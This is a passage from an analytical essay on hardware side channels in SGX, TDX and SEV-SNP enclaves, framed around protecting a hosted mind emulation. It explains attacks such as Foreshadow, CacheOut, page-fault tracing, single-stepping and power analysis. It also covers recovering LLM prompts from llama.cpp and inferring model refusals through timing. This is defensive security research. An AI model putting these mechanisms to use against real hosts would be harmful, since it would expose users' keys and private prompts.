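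Emptying the cache on exit doesn't protect the enclave while it is running, because a program on the core's other thread can still share its cache. Intel responded by recording in each attestation whether HyperThreading was on, and left whoever checked the attestation to decide whether to accept that. It also made the sealing keys depend on the setting, so an enclave that sealed data with HyperThreading off could not open it with HyperThreading on.

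A mind's trustee would have had good reason to insist that the host turn off HyperThreading. But turning it off affects every program on the machine, and Intel had advertised gains of up to 30% from the feature, so the host would have had good reason to resist. Because the sealing keys are linked to the setting, a host that changed it could also leave a mind unable to open its stored memories until someone changed it back.

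The original Foreshadow team consistently failed to read anything outside the first-level cache. Schwarzl, Schuster and colleagues later showed that a slightly modified attack could also leak data from the larger third-level cache, which means that a flaw can reach further than the published attack on it. They also found that many versions of the Linux kernel remained exposed with every recommended protection turned on.

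Intel's investigation of Foreshadow, which researchers had found while studying SGX, also turned up two related attacks that did not involve enclaves. In one of them, a malicious virtual machine could read data belonging to the hypervisor or to other virtual machines on the same server, so the flaw threatened ordinary cloud computing too.

### Attacks that need the enclave's own code

Spectre, which researchers disclosed alongside Meltdown, instead exploits the processor's predictions about which path a program will take. The processor bases these predictions on records of earlier branches, which different programs can share. An attacker can run code that fills the records with misleading history, so that the processor briefly takes a wrong path through the victim's program. If code on that path, known as a gadget, reads a secret and uses it to choose a memory address, it leaves a trace that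 the attacker can detect by timing memory accesses.

*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) applied this idea to enclaves. The enclave is allowed to read its own memory, so SGX does not return its dummy value. The paper reports results much like Foreshadow's. The researchers extracted a sealing key while an enclave was using it, and their experiments suggested that an attacker could then decrypt the enclave's stored data on a different machine. They also read the memory of Intel's quoting enclave and obtained the key that protects its attestation key.

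Unlike Foreshadow, a Spectre-type attack needs a suitable gadget inside the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that a developer could in theory stop Spectre-type attacks by removing every gadget, whereas Foreshadow would work against a perfectly written enclave.

That defense looks least realistic for a protected virtual machine, the kind of enclave a mind would probably use. It contains a whole operating system, which gives an attacker millions of lines of code to search for a gadget. Even a small SGX program usually includes library code that its developer did not write. A trustee could ask for an emulator compiled with protections against Spectre, but could not reasonably expect anyone to certify that no gadget remained.

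### The same kind of leak, again and again

Researchers soon found other places inside the processor where data could leak. Several of these discoveries are data-sampling attacks, in which the attacker collects whatever other programs have left in the processor's internal buffers, rather than naming an address to read, and then picks out the useful parts.

ZombieLoad (2019) took data from the fill buffers, which hold data on its way into the first-level cache. When the processor couldn't complete a read and had to repeat it, it could briefly supply old data from a fill buffer, even data belonging to another program. In *Fallout*, Canella, Genkin and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in the store buffer, which holds values waiting to be written to memory. A read could receive a value meant for a different address. The attack worked on processors that Intel had built to resist Meltdown.

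Intel responded by having processors overwrite these buffers when switching between programs. CacheOut (2020) bypassed this defense. When the first-level cache discards data to make room, some of the data can pass into a fill buffer, where an attacker can sample it after the overwrite. The attacker can also force the cache to discard particular data, giving some choice over what leaks. A companion attack, SGAxe, used CacheOut to extract attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave. With these keys, outsiders could again forge attestations, two years after Foreshadow.

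ÆPIC Leak (2022) obtained data through ordinary reads, without relying on speculation or timing. Software reads the settings of the APIC, the part of the processor that handles interrupts, as if they were locations in memory. On some Intel chips, reading unused locations in that range returned leftover data from transfers between the second- and third-level caches. Only privileged software could do this, which protected most users but not enclaves, because an enclave's host has that privilege. Intel again issued microcode updates.

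In 2023 Daniel Moghimi disclosed Downfall, an attack that exploits gather, an instruction that collects values scattered around memory and is useful for fast numerical work. When many Intel processors ran gather speculatively, they passed on old contents of an internal buffer shared by programs on the same core. Intel's microcode fix blocks this but can make some programs take up to 50% longer to run. An emulated brain might be among the programs slowed the most, since following a neuron's connections means looking up values scattered across memory.

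*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack on AMD's enclaves. AMD's first-level cache can keep a given piece of data in any of several places, called ways. To save time, the processor predicts the right way from a short hash of the address and compares the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker who picks an address whose hash matches that of the protected data's address can make the processor briefly select the protected data.

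AMD had already disclosed part of the problem in July 2025 as the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that also leak data through instruction timing. SKYFALL showed that the processor computes the same hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, and that AMD's earlier fixes had left gaps.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how Skyfall does this to AMD's SEV-SNP virtual machines. (Mior is a separate attack on the way SEV-SNP starts up.) A hostile hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and after a failed start it skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor can then read what is left.

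The team used this method to recover a virtual machine's saved registers and the key that encrypted its disk. To make the key easier to recover, they altered the test machine's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real host could not make that change to a machine running someone else's mind, but the team said the host could instead step through the machine's execution until the key appeared. SKYFALL can also read a protected machine's ordinary memory, though with tighter limits. AMD's list of fixes includes microcode dated 12 August, which customers must get through their server's manufacturer. A trustee renting an AMD machine today would need to confirm that the host had installed it.

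### Separate bugs or one design habit

Chip makers respond to each flaw separately, with an identifying number, a list of affected processors and an update. When Foreshadow became public, Intel told eWEEK that microcode it had released earlier that year, together with new operating system and hypervisor updates, addressed the problem (*Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack*, 2018). On this view, the enclave's design is sound and the flaws are mistakes in particular chips.

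Foreshadow's discoverers partly agreed. Anjuna, a company that sells software for enclaves, quotes them as writing in their paper that the attack "exploits a microarchitectural implementation bug" and leaves the design of SGX intact. A processor's architecture is its published description of what each instruction does, and its microarchitecture is the hidden machinery that carries out those instructions. Nobody found a mistake in SGX's rules against outsiders reading enclave memory, but the microarchitecture failed to enforce them.

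Van Bulck and colleagues nevertheless concluded more generally that speculating across a memory protection boundary is dangerous whenever hardware side channels exist, and that designers should avoid it or guard it explicitly. Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* attributed more of the problem to enclaves sharing caches and other parts of the processor with the software they are supposed to keep out.

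The flaws have different causes in a narrow sense. A designer could have fixed Foreshadow's cache lookup without touching the gather instruction, and ÆPIC Leak shows that speculation isn't always involved. The flaws also affect different chips from two companies. If these were unrelated mistakes, a chip with all its updates would be about as trustworthy as any other well-tested product.

The sequence of flaws suggests otherwise. Fallout worked on chips with a hardware defense against Meltdown, CacheOut evaded the defense against ZombieLoad, and SKYFALL used gaps in the defense against the Transient Scheduler Attacks. Each time, the maker had blocked the leak that researchers had reported, but data could still leak through nearby parts of the processor. Processors keep using data before they finish checking who is entitled to it, and they keep leaving old data in places that several programs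 share. Both practices make processors faster, so makers have a strong commercial reason to continue them.

These flaws therefore seem to come from one design habit, or perhaps two that often occur together. A trustee should check a chip against the list of known flaws, but a clean result means only that nobody has published a working attack on that chip with those updates. A processor that reserved cores and caches for a mind, and cleared everything when the mind left, would be more reassuring. It would still need testing, but it would remove much of the sharing these attacks depend on.

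### Copying a mind or stealing its key

A mind's size might seem to protect it from these leaks. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the storage that emulations would need at different levels of detail. For a model that simulates individual neurons and the pulses between them, it assumes 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each, which is 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10^16 bits.

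How long copying would take depends on the speed of the leak. Desde Linux's *A new Foreshadow attack affects Intel, AMD, IBM and ARM processors* reported that the later variant of Foreshadow, which can reach the third-level cache, moved about 10 bits per second from one ordinary program to another. Against an SGX enclave, it took 15 minutes to recover a 32-bit value from a register. The original Foreshadow could bring a whole page into the cache at once and may have been much faster, so the table also gives times for an assumed speed of one megabyte per second.

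| What the attacker takes | At 10 bits per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit storage key | 13 seconds | 16 millionths of a second |
| 256-bit signing key | 26 seconds | 32 millionths of a second |
| One terabyte of the mind | 25,000 years | 12 days |
| The whole mind, through one leak | 200 million years | 250 years |

Nobody could copy the mind byte by byte at the slower speed, but at the faster one its size protects it less than the last row suggests. No single server today holds 8,000 terabytes in memory, so the mind would be spread over many machines, all controlled by its host. If each of 8,000 machines held one terabyte, the host could attack them all at once and finish in 12 days. Since Foreshadow worked on an enclave that wasn't running, the host could also keep the mind paused until the copy was complete.

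A host trying to steal a stored mind would rarely need to read all of it through the leak. It already has the encrypted file on its disks, so it needs only the storage key. A 128-bit key is 500 trillion times smaller than the mind. Even at the very slow rate in the SGX demonstration, reading the key would take about an hour, provided the enclave kept it in place or used it repeatedly. The host could then decrypt the file on its own computers at full speed.

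The signing key that produces attestations is nearly as short. A thief who has it can set up a false enclave and receive minds from trustees who have done the checks correctly, but cannot use it to open anything already stored. Each mind would arrive with whatever keys its trustee provided, and no real enclave would protect it from the thief.

Leaks of bulk data and leaks of keys call for different precautions. Emptying caches and separating programs slow an attacker down, which helps protect 8,000 terabytes of data but does little to protect a 16-byte key. A flaw that security researchers rate as minor because it leaks slowly, or only from registers, could still expose all of a mind's data by leaking the key that encrypts it.

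Van Bulck and colleagues ended their conference slides by advising enclave designers to avoid single points of failure. One way to follow that advice for a stored mind is to divide the file into a million pieces, each encrypted with its own unrelated key. An attacker limited to 10 bits per second would then need about five months to read all the keys. At a megabyte per second, it would take 16 seconds, so the precaution only helps against slow leaks. It also fails if the enclave keeps the keys in a list encrypted under one master key, which is the convenient way to store them.

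The trustee could hold the keys on another machine and release each one only when the mind needed the data that key unlocks. A mind that seldom used its childhood memories would then seldom expose their keys. But the processor must hold a key whenever the enclave decrypts something, and the SKYFALL team took their disk key during decryption.

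## Hiding what memory access and timing reveal about thought

An enclave can leak a mind's thoughts even if the processor never exposes a decrypted byte. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but not which parts the enclave uses or when. The host can often learn both, because it manages the enclave's memory in pages (usually 4,096 bytes each), shares caches with the enclave, and can interrupt it at any moment.

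Suppose a program in an enclave looks up words in an encrypted dictionary, and the host knows from a public copy of the program where each word's entry is stored. The host can't read the entries, but it can tell which word the program looked up by seeing which location the program read. An emulated brain that recalls a face has to read the connections that store the face, so its memories could leak in a similar way.

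### Watching pages

When a program needs a page that isn't currently available, the processor pauses the program and reports a page fault. The operating system then supplies the page and lets the program continue. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how a hostile operating system can use these faults to spy on a protected program. It marks selected pages as missing, although they are still in memory. When the program tries to use one, the fault reveals which page it was. The operating system records the page, restores it, marks the previous one as missing again and resumes the program. This produces a list of pages in the order the program used them.

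The list contains no measurement errors, so one run can be enough. Most earlier side channels were noisy, so attackers had to average many runs over the same secret. That limited them mainly to cryptographic keys, which programs use repeatedly. A thought may occur only once, so an attack that needs only one run is a much greater threat to a mind.

SGX reports only the page number of a fault to the operating system, not the exact address. One page can hold several functions, but Xu and colleagues could usually tell them apart by the two or three pages that faulted just before the call. They tested the method on prototypes of two systems for protecting programs: Haven, which was designed for SGX, and InkTag, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. SGX chips were not yet available, so the Haven tests ran on an ordinary processor.

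Their first target was FreeType, a library that draws text on screen. FreeType follows a different path through its code for each character, so the number of page faults identified the character. The team had it draw *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, nearly 40,000 words, and recovered the book without error in all ten runs.

Their second target, the spell checker Hunspell, looks up each word in a table. Some words shared the same pattern of page accesses, so the team used a language model to choose the most likely one. They recovered about 89% of the book's words exactly on Haven and 90% on InkTag, and most of the remaining words lacked only a prefix or suffix. The third target, an image decoder, does less work on smooth parts of a picture than on detailed parts. The team recovered rough outlines of 18 test pictures by counting page faults for each small square of the image. The main features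 of most pictures were easy to identify.

On Haven, drawing the book took 19.3 seconds under attack instead of 5.2. Drawing roughly a screenful of text took half a second instead of a fifth of a second, a delay that Xu and colleagues thought could pass for ordinary variation. A mind would find such delays even harder to notice, since its thinking would slow down along with everything else in the enclave. To detect them, it would need a clock that the host didn't control.

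Intel tried to close this channel in TDX. The host can no longer directly edit the tables that control the guest's pages and must go through the TDX module, which is software signed by Intel. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) still obtained page traces in *TDXRay*. The module lets a host temporarily block chosen pages for tasks such as moving a guest to another machine. If the guest accesses a blocked page, the module reports the fault to the host. Customers who don't need this function currently cannot switch it off. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the host can watch pages more directly, and AMD explicitly excludes such monitoring from what its technology protects against.

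### Watching the cache

An attacker who can tell which cache lines an enclave uses can locate its memory accesses more precisely than one who can see only which pages it uses, because each page contains 64 lines of 64 bytes.

In Prime+Probe, a classic cache attack, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim has pushed that data out by using memory that maps to the same part of the cache. Other programs can push data out too, which makes the signal noisy.

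A hostile operating system can remove much of this noise by deciding what else runs and when. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado (2017), in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, presented two more side channels and argued that an operating system is in a much better position than an ordinary attacker because it controls the machine. Another team tracked an SGX enclave's memory patterns by counting cache misses in a program running alongside it.

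TDX guests are exposed as well. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues timed an instruction that removes a line from the cache, which takes slightly different time depending on whether the line was there. Earlier versions of this attack required the attacker and victim to share memory, but on TDX it worked on any location in the guest's memory. They recovered a full encryption key by observing 8,986 encryptions. The cipher software they attacked used lookup tables, which many modern versions avoid because the position of each lookup depends on the key.

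Hornetz and colleagues found a more precise signal. If a host tries to read a line of a TDX guest's memory, it receives meaningless data, but the attempt takes longer if the guest has recently used that line, and longer still if the guest has written to it. The host can therefore distinguish data that the guest changes from data that it only reads. If an emulation stored what it learned by changing the strength of its connections, the host could use these writes to locate a new memory as it formed.

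### Stopping after every instruction

A host can tell two branches of a program apart even when they sit in the same page and the same cache line. It can single-step the enclave, interrupting it after every instruction, and count how many instructions it runs. If the program executes five instructions when a bit of a key is 1 and two when it is 0, the count reveals the bit.

An ordinary timer isn't accurate enough to interrupt a fast processor after exactly one instruction. SGX-Step, a research tool for attacking SGX, slows the next instruction by clearing a marker in the page table that the processor then has to set again. This gives the interrupt a much longer window in which to arrive. The tool also checks the marker to see whether the enclave made progress.

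Intel's response for SGX was AEX-Notify. After each interruption, a short routine inside the enclave runs before the program resumes. It loads the code and data that the next instruction will need, so the instruction finishes too quickly for an interrupt to hit it reliably. It also adds a delay at random, to make it harder for the host to tell whether an interrupt arrived during the routine or after it. Enclaves have to opt in.

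Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) showed in *AEX-NStep* that an attacker could still learn secrets by counting interrupts. They ran a program on the same processor core as the enclave and measured how the two competed for the core's resources, which revealed how far the protective routine had got. They also turned off the core's caches, which slowed the enclave by a factor of 275 to 500. For one common kind of instruction that uses memory, they correctly identified about 45% of the interrupts as landing after the routine had advanced the program by exactly one instruction.

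The defense still made attacks take far more time and interrupts. Recovering a six-letter secret took eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts, while the same attack on an unprotected enclave took less than a second and 73 interrupts. In a second attack, the team watched an enclave produce 922,933 digital signatures over nearly six hours, picked out the few that used unusually large random numbers, and recovered the signing key from them.

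Both attacks needed HyperThreading, so in this form they would fail if a mind's trustee had it turned off. The attack on the six-letter secret also had to average many runs over the same data, so it would be of little use against a passing thought unless the host could rewind the mind and make it think the same thing again.

If the guest makes too little progress between interrupts, Intel's TDX module runs a random number of the guest's instructions before handing control back to the host. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, evaded the check by lowering the processor's clock speed, which made the guest seem to have had enough time. They also found that the defense left a trace in the cache each time it returned to the guest, so an attacker could count instructions while the defense was active.

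Intel then began checking progress by counting instructions instead of measuring time. Rauscher and colleagues found they could predict the module's random choices by running their own guest on the same core. They single-stepped TDX with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than attackers had managed with no defense in place. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel has announced plans to fix this too.

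AMD's machines are no safer from single-stepping. Wilke's dissertation demonstrates it on SEV-SNP, and *Obelix* (2025), a paper on software defenses, reported that nobody had proposed a countermeasure for AMD's technology or Arm's equivalent.

### Recovering prompts and programs from enclaves

The clearest evidence of what these channels could reveal about a mind comes from language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer converts them by looking each one up in a table, so the entries it reads depend on the text.

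Hornetz and colleagues attacked this step in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, inside a TDX guest. The tokenizer's table is divided into short lists. The tokenizer applies a public formula to each fragment to choose a list, then goes through that list until it finds a match. The team used page faults to follow the tokenizer from one lookup to the next and cache measurements to see which entries it visited.

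The attackers first had to find the table in the guest's memory. They sent the model prompts that repeated a single token and noted which pages were accessed more often. This took about six hours and had to be repeated only when the program restarted. After that, they could recover a prompt by watching the guest as it processed the prompt once.

They tested the attack on 500 questions, using another language model to clean up the results. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original, and 287 questions were recovered perfectly. With Google's Gemma 3, the average similarity was 94.2%, and 316 were perfect. They also invented 500 personal profiles and recovered the full credit card details from 79% of them with Llama and 94% with Gemma. Processing a question under surveillance took a fraction of a second, so a user would hardly notice.

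Running the model on a confidential GPU would not have prevented this attack, because the tokenizer usually runs on the CPU. A secret vocabulary would have prevented this form of the attack, but most models use public ones. In November 2025, the team notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anything a hosted mind heard or read as text could leak at this point. Hornetz and colleagues say the method could also be extended to a model's responses. If a mind of this type reasoned in words and converted its reasoning to text, the host might be able to read that too.

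Other experiments recovered information about the program itself. In *Lost in the Pages*, Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) attacked WebAssembly software on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. An interpreter reads each WebAssembly instruction and carries it out using several of the processor's own instructions, which gave the attacker more to observe. Adding two numbers, for example, took eight. They combined single-stepping with page faults and recovered more than 70% of the code in most cases. Like the interpreter, a brain emulator would be a public program that works through a private description. If it used different code for different kinds of neuron, a host might learn part of the brain's structure this way.

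Even without page faults or single-stepping, a host can learn what an enclave is doing from how long its operations take. In *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied SGX enclaves that analyze continuous flows of data. They timed known operations on their own system, trained a model on the results and used it to identify unknown operations with up to 92% success. A host can make this easier by limiting the available memory so that only one operation can run at a time. If an emulator gave each brain region its own enclave, a host could similarly time each region separately.

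### Leaks seen on GPUs and networks

Researchers have found many more leaks from neural networks running outside enclaves. These leaks show what an attacker could learn if the same signals were available on protected hardware, but in most cases nobody has tested whether they are.

Nvidia lets an owner divide one GPU among up to seven users, each with a separate part of the cache, and says this design prevents cache attacks in its confidential mode. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a leak between these partitions on an H100. Whenever a program starts a new task on the GPU, the hardware issues commands that keep memory operations in order, and those commands slightly delay certain reads in other partitions. By timing such reads, a user in another partition could recognize which language model was running and estimate the number of input and output tokens. The team couldn't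 test partitions in confidential mode because Nvidia had not released the necessary driver.

Giving each user a whole GPU doesn't remove every leak. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak between two GPUs that shared a server's main memory. A program on one GPU timed its own reads from that memory, and the reads slowed down when a model on the other GPU accessed many different pages. The length of each slow period revealed the length of the model's answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals were shorter than their answers, it also revealed whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

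These were also ordinary GPUs. The attack failed on about a third of fresh runs, and a production system that moved data in bursts didn't leak measurably. Assigning the GPUs to separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

Some networks reveal more because they use different parts for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the sequence of experts depends on the text. *GateBleed*, an attack on ordinary Intel processors, exploits a unit for matrix arithmetic that powers down when idle. According to the *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026), waking the unit can take up to 20,000 processor cycles, so an attacker can tell from the time a calculation takes whether the unit was recently in use. The attacker is an ordinary program on the same machine, and it tries to learn things such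 as which expert the model selected and whether a particular item was in the model's training data.

Caching can also reveal what someone has recently asked. Many services store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the reply starts sooner. If customers share this cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins and test the guess by how quickly the reply starts. A mind that kept recently used memories ready for faster recall would have a similar problem, because a visitor could ask about a subject and judge from the delay whether the mind had recently been thinking about it.

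An attacker who can observe network traffic may not need access to the machine. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) collects several attacks on encrypted conversations with language models. One of them, Whisper Leak, infers the topic of a prompt from the traffic. Another exploits speculative decoding, in which a faster method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The number of correct predictions depends on the text and affects how many tokens are sent at once. In one test, attackers identified queries with 24% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% by chance. Enclaves would not stop this type of attack, because the signal is in messages that have already left the machine.

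### Making every run look the same

The most thorough defense is fixed-pattern execution, in which a program's timing and memory accesses do not depend on its secret data. To choose between two values a and b according to a secret bit s, a program would normally take one branch or the other. A fixed-pattern program computes both values and combines them:

result = s · a + (1 − s) · b

A program can use a secret bit s to select a value, a if s is 1 and b if s is 0, while the processor does the same work either way. To look up a secret position in a table, the program reads every entry and keeps only the one at that position. Someone also has to check the compiled program because, as Dutly and colleagues note, compilers can introduce instructions or branches that the programmer had carefully avoided. They found a two-instruction difference in a cryptographic routine designed to do equal work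 for every bit.

Reading a whole table becomes slow as the table grows. Oblivious RAM is faster for large tables and hides the location of each access by constantly moving the data. A common version arranges the data in a tree of small buckets and assigns each item to a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch an item, the program reads every bucket on its path, assigns the item to a new random path, and writes the buckets back under fresh encryption. The host sees the program read a random path every time, even if it keeps fetching the same item.

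A tree holding N items has about log₂ N levels. With four items in each bucket, one fetch touches roughly 4 log₂ N places. For a million items, that is about 80 places, compared with a million for reading the whole table. The program also needs a private record of where each item is, and it has to hide its accesses to that record.

Hornetz and colleagues found that replacing a tokenizer's table with an oblivious one made each token take 52 to 369 times as long to look up, depending on the settings. Each lookup still took only microseconds, so for short prompts the added delay was small compared with the time the model took to answer. But the lookup is a tiny part of running a language model, so this result doesn't show how much delay protecting the whole computation this way would add.

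Enclaves themselves add little overhead by comparison. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran language models on a confidential H100 GPU and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. For large models, the protection added less than 1% to the response time. It included encryption and attestation but did not hide the pattern of memory accesses.

Chip vendors generally leave it to programmers to hide memory access patterns and timing. Intel excludes such side channels from the threats TDX addresses, and *Obelix* describes the same policy for SGX. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 calls the defenses against single-stepping "defense-in-depth," meaning extra obstacles behind the main protections.

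The policy is reasonable for cryptography, where the sensitive code is small and specialists know how to write it. Xu and colleagues accepted that SGX's protections seemed adequate for the small security programs it was meant to run. The policy is harder to defend for TDX and SEV-SNP, which host large existing applications. Hornetz and colleagues point out that developers lack practical tools for finding these leaks, let alone removing them. If a trustee asked whether a machine met its vendor's security guarantees, the truthful answer could be yes even though the host could follow the mind's memory accesses.

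Hornetz and colleagues suggest hardware changes that would let a guest lock the arrangement of its critical pages so that the host can't block them, and would keep the host's access attempts from interfering with the guest's data in caches. In the meantime, software in the guest could count page faults and raise an alarm when there are too many. For a mind, the alarm may come too late, because one recorded run can be enough to reveal its thoughts.

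### An illustration: watching neurons fire

The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. It reuses the emulation from the earlier estimate of copying times, with 10^15 connections of 8 bytes each on 8,000 machines, and assumes 10^11 neurons that each fire about once a second. The emulator advances in one-millisecond steps and, to save work, updates a neuron's outgoing connections only when that neuron fires.

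If each neuron fires about once a second, the emulator accesses the connections of about 0.1% of the neurons, or 100 million, in each one-millisecond step. Which neurons these are depends on what the mind is thinking. A complete record of these accesses would show every neuron that fired and the millisecond when it did, which is more than any brain scanner can capture today.

Page faults would be precise enough for the host to get this record. Each neuron has about 10,000 outgoing connections, which take up 80,000 bytes, or about 20 pages. If the emulator stores them together, most of those pages hold only that neuron's connections. The host can block one such page for each neuron and log the faults.

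On each machine about 12,500 neurons fire in every step. Xu and colleagues measured about half a microsecond per page fault on Haven. At that speed, handling the faults on one processor core would add about 6 milliseconds to every step. A mind that normally ran at human speed would slow down about sevenfold. Faults in a protected virtual machine would probably take longer, but a host could watch one neuron in a hundred and slow the mind by only about 6%.

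The host would still have to work out what the neurons meant. It could do this the way Hornetz and colleagues located tokens, by giving the mind known inputs and noting which pages responded. A host that supplied the mind's sight and hearing could do this as often as it liked. Storing the neurons in a secret random order would not help for long, since the same page would still respond whenever the mind saw the same face.

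Single-stepping, the most precise of these methods, is much less useful for observing thought. Each machine performs about 125 billion connection updates for every second of the mind's experience. Even if each update took only one instruction, stepping through one second of experience on one core, at 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, would take nearly 15 years. Single-stepping is therefore mainly a threat to the mind's keys, and an attacker could learn more about its thoughts from the much cruder page-fault attack.

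The emulator could hide its memory access pattern by accessing every connection at every step, whether or not the neuron it came from had fired. This takes about 1,000 times as much synaptic work. If that work accounted for most of the running time, a mind that previously ran at human speed would need nearly three years on the same hardware to live through one day.

Oblivious RAM might take less computation. A tree of 10^11 neurons has about 37 levels, so fetching one neuron's connections would touch about 150 places instead of one. The number of fetches in each step would still reveal how active the brain was, so the emulator would have to make the same number every step, adding dummy fetches when activity was low. Allowing for twice the average activity would bring the total to about 300 times the original work, not counting the work of hiding the record of where the data is stored. If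 more neurons fired than the limit allowed, some would have to wait for the next step, which could alter the thought.

| Method | Connections touched per second of experience | What the host learns from memory accesses |
|---|---|---|
| Update only neurons that fire | 10^15 | Which neurons fire, and when |
| Oblivious RAM with a fixed number of fetches | About 3 × 10^17 | Only that the mind is running |
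| Touch every connection at every step | 10^18 | Only that the mind is running |

The last two rows assume that nothing else in the program depends on secret data. They also leave out power readings and repeated ciphertext, which can reveal something about the values themselves.

The extra computation needed to hide these patterns would vary with the kind of mind. An ordinary dense neural network uses all its weights for every token, so its main calculations already follow a nearly fixed pattern. A mixture-of-experts model is more like the emulator that updates only active neurons, and it would lose much of its efficiency if it had to run every expert for every token. The techniques that make large minds practical to run often skip unnecessary work, and an observer can learn from what they skip.

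### What a fixed pattern leaves visible

Even if every step of a mind's computation looked the same, the host could still see when the mind was running. If the mind paused to sleep, the host would know its waking hours. The mind could hide them by running at the same rate through the night, with dummy calculations if necessary, but it would have to pay for the extra computing.

Messages need similar treatment. Encryption hides the words but usually leaves their length and timing visible, and the attacks on language models show how much an observer can infer from them. A mind could send a packet of exactly 1,000 characters every ten seconds, filling it with random data when it had nothing to say. It would have to split longer messages across several packets, and an urgent message might have to wait. Rounding each message up to the nearest thousand characters would use less bandwidth, but the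 host would still see when the mind spoke and roughly how much it said.

The host will always know the total running time, because it supplies the processor and the electricity. It would also notice if the mind asked for more computing power during a crisis. The mind could limit what this reveals by buying processor time in large fixed blocks, well in advance, and using each block in full even if it didn't need to.

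## Guarding against power measurement and voltage tampering

Fixed-pattern execution can hide which parts of memory a mind uses, but the processor still draws slightly more power for some values than for others. A host that measures these differences closely enough can recover keys, and one that disturbs the power supply can make an enclave produce wrong results.

### Why power depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage, and switching between the two takes energy. The power it spends on switching is roughly

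P = α · C · V² · f

where C is the electrical capacity of the circuits, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the chance that a given bit switches during a clock cycle. The data affects α. If a register holding 00000000 receives 11111111, eight bits switch, but if it receives 00000001, only one does.

In a single reading, noise from the processor's other activity hides such a small difference, but averaging many readings reveals it. If the random noise in one reading has a typical size of σ, the noise in the average of N readings is σ/√N. A difference of σ/100 is invisible in one reading, but in the average of a million readings it is ten times larger than the remaining noise.

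An attacker can recover a key from differences in power by guessing one byte at a time. For each guess, the attacker predicts how many bits would switch if it were right, then compares the predictions with the readings. The correct guess matches best. A 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so testing the bytes separately takes 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

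### Reading the processor's own energy meter

Power attacks used to require probes and physical access. In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used the energy counters in Intel processors to steal keys from SGX enclaves.

The fastest counter updated every 50 microseconds, which is more than 100,000 clock cycles on a modern processor. To compensate when attacking AES, the team had the enclave encrypt the same block about 16 million times for each reading. They recovered the key in 26 hours under quiet conditions. In a more realistic test, 277 hours of readings gave them 12 of the key's 16 bytes, which left few enough to find by trying every combination. The attacking program needed no special privileges. The enclave used AES instructions that Intel had designed to prevent timing and cache leaks.

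A hostile operating system could also single-step an enclave to a chosen instruction, then keep interrupting that instruction before it finished, so that the processor started it hundreds of times. This revealed which kind of instruction was running even if the enclave ran the program only once. The team recovered a 512-bit RSA key, much shorter than those in normal use, in 100 minutes without an error. They could not recover AES keys by repeating a single instruction.

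Linux developers restricted the counters to administrators, but this doesn't stop a host, which has administrator access. Intel therefore also changed the microcode. According to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, processors with SGX enabled now report filtered figures, and TDX uses the same filter. The first version of the filter estimated energy use from the processor's activity and could be wrong by up to 50%. In 2021 Intel replaced this method by adding random noise and changing how often the figures update. In 2024 it extended the filter to another counter and, on server chips, made the noise grow with power use.

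Adding noise to the power readings slows an attack, but an attacker may still be able to average the noise away. If the readings become ten times as noisy, the attacker needs 100 times as many. More data is at risk than earlier work had shown. *Collide+Power*, by Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, found that power use can depend on a victim's data merely because that data shares a cache or buffer with the attacker's.

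### Power attacks on AMD's enclaves

AMD's processors report energy use for each core separately, which cuts out noise from other cores, but they update the figure only once a millisecond. In *PWRLEAK*, Wang, Li and colleagues used these reports to attack the first version of SEV. They located the target instruction through page faults and single-stepping, then interrupted it repeatedly to build up a measurable difference in energy use.

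After about 80 hours of readings, the attack had correctly recovered 427 of the 512 bits of an RSA private key. Random guessing would get about 256 right, so the leak was real, but the attackers had no easy way to tell which bits were wrong. The attack also gave a host little it didn't already have, because the first version of SEV already let the host read the guest's registers. AMD rated the attack low severity.

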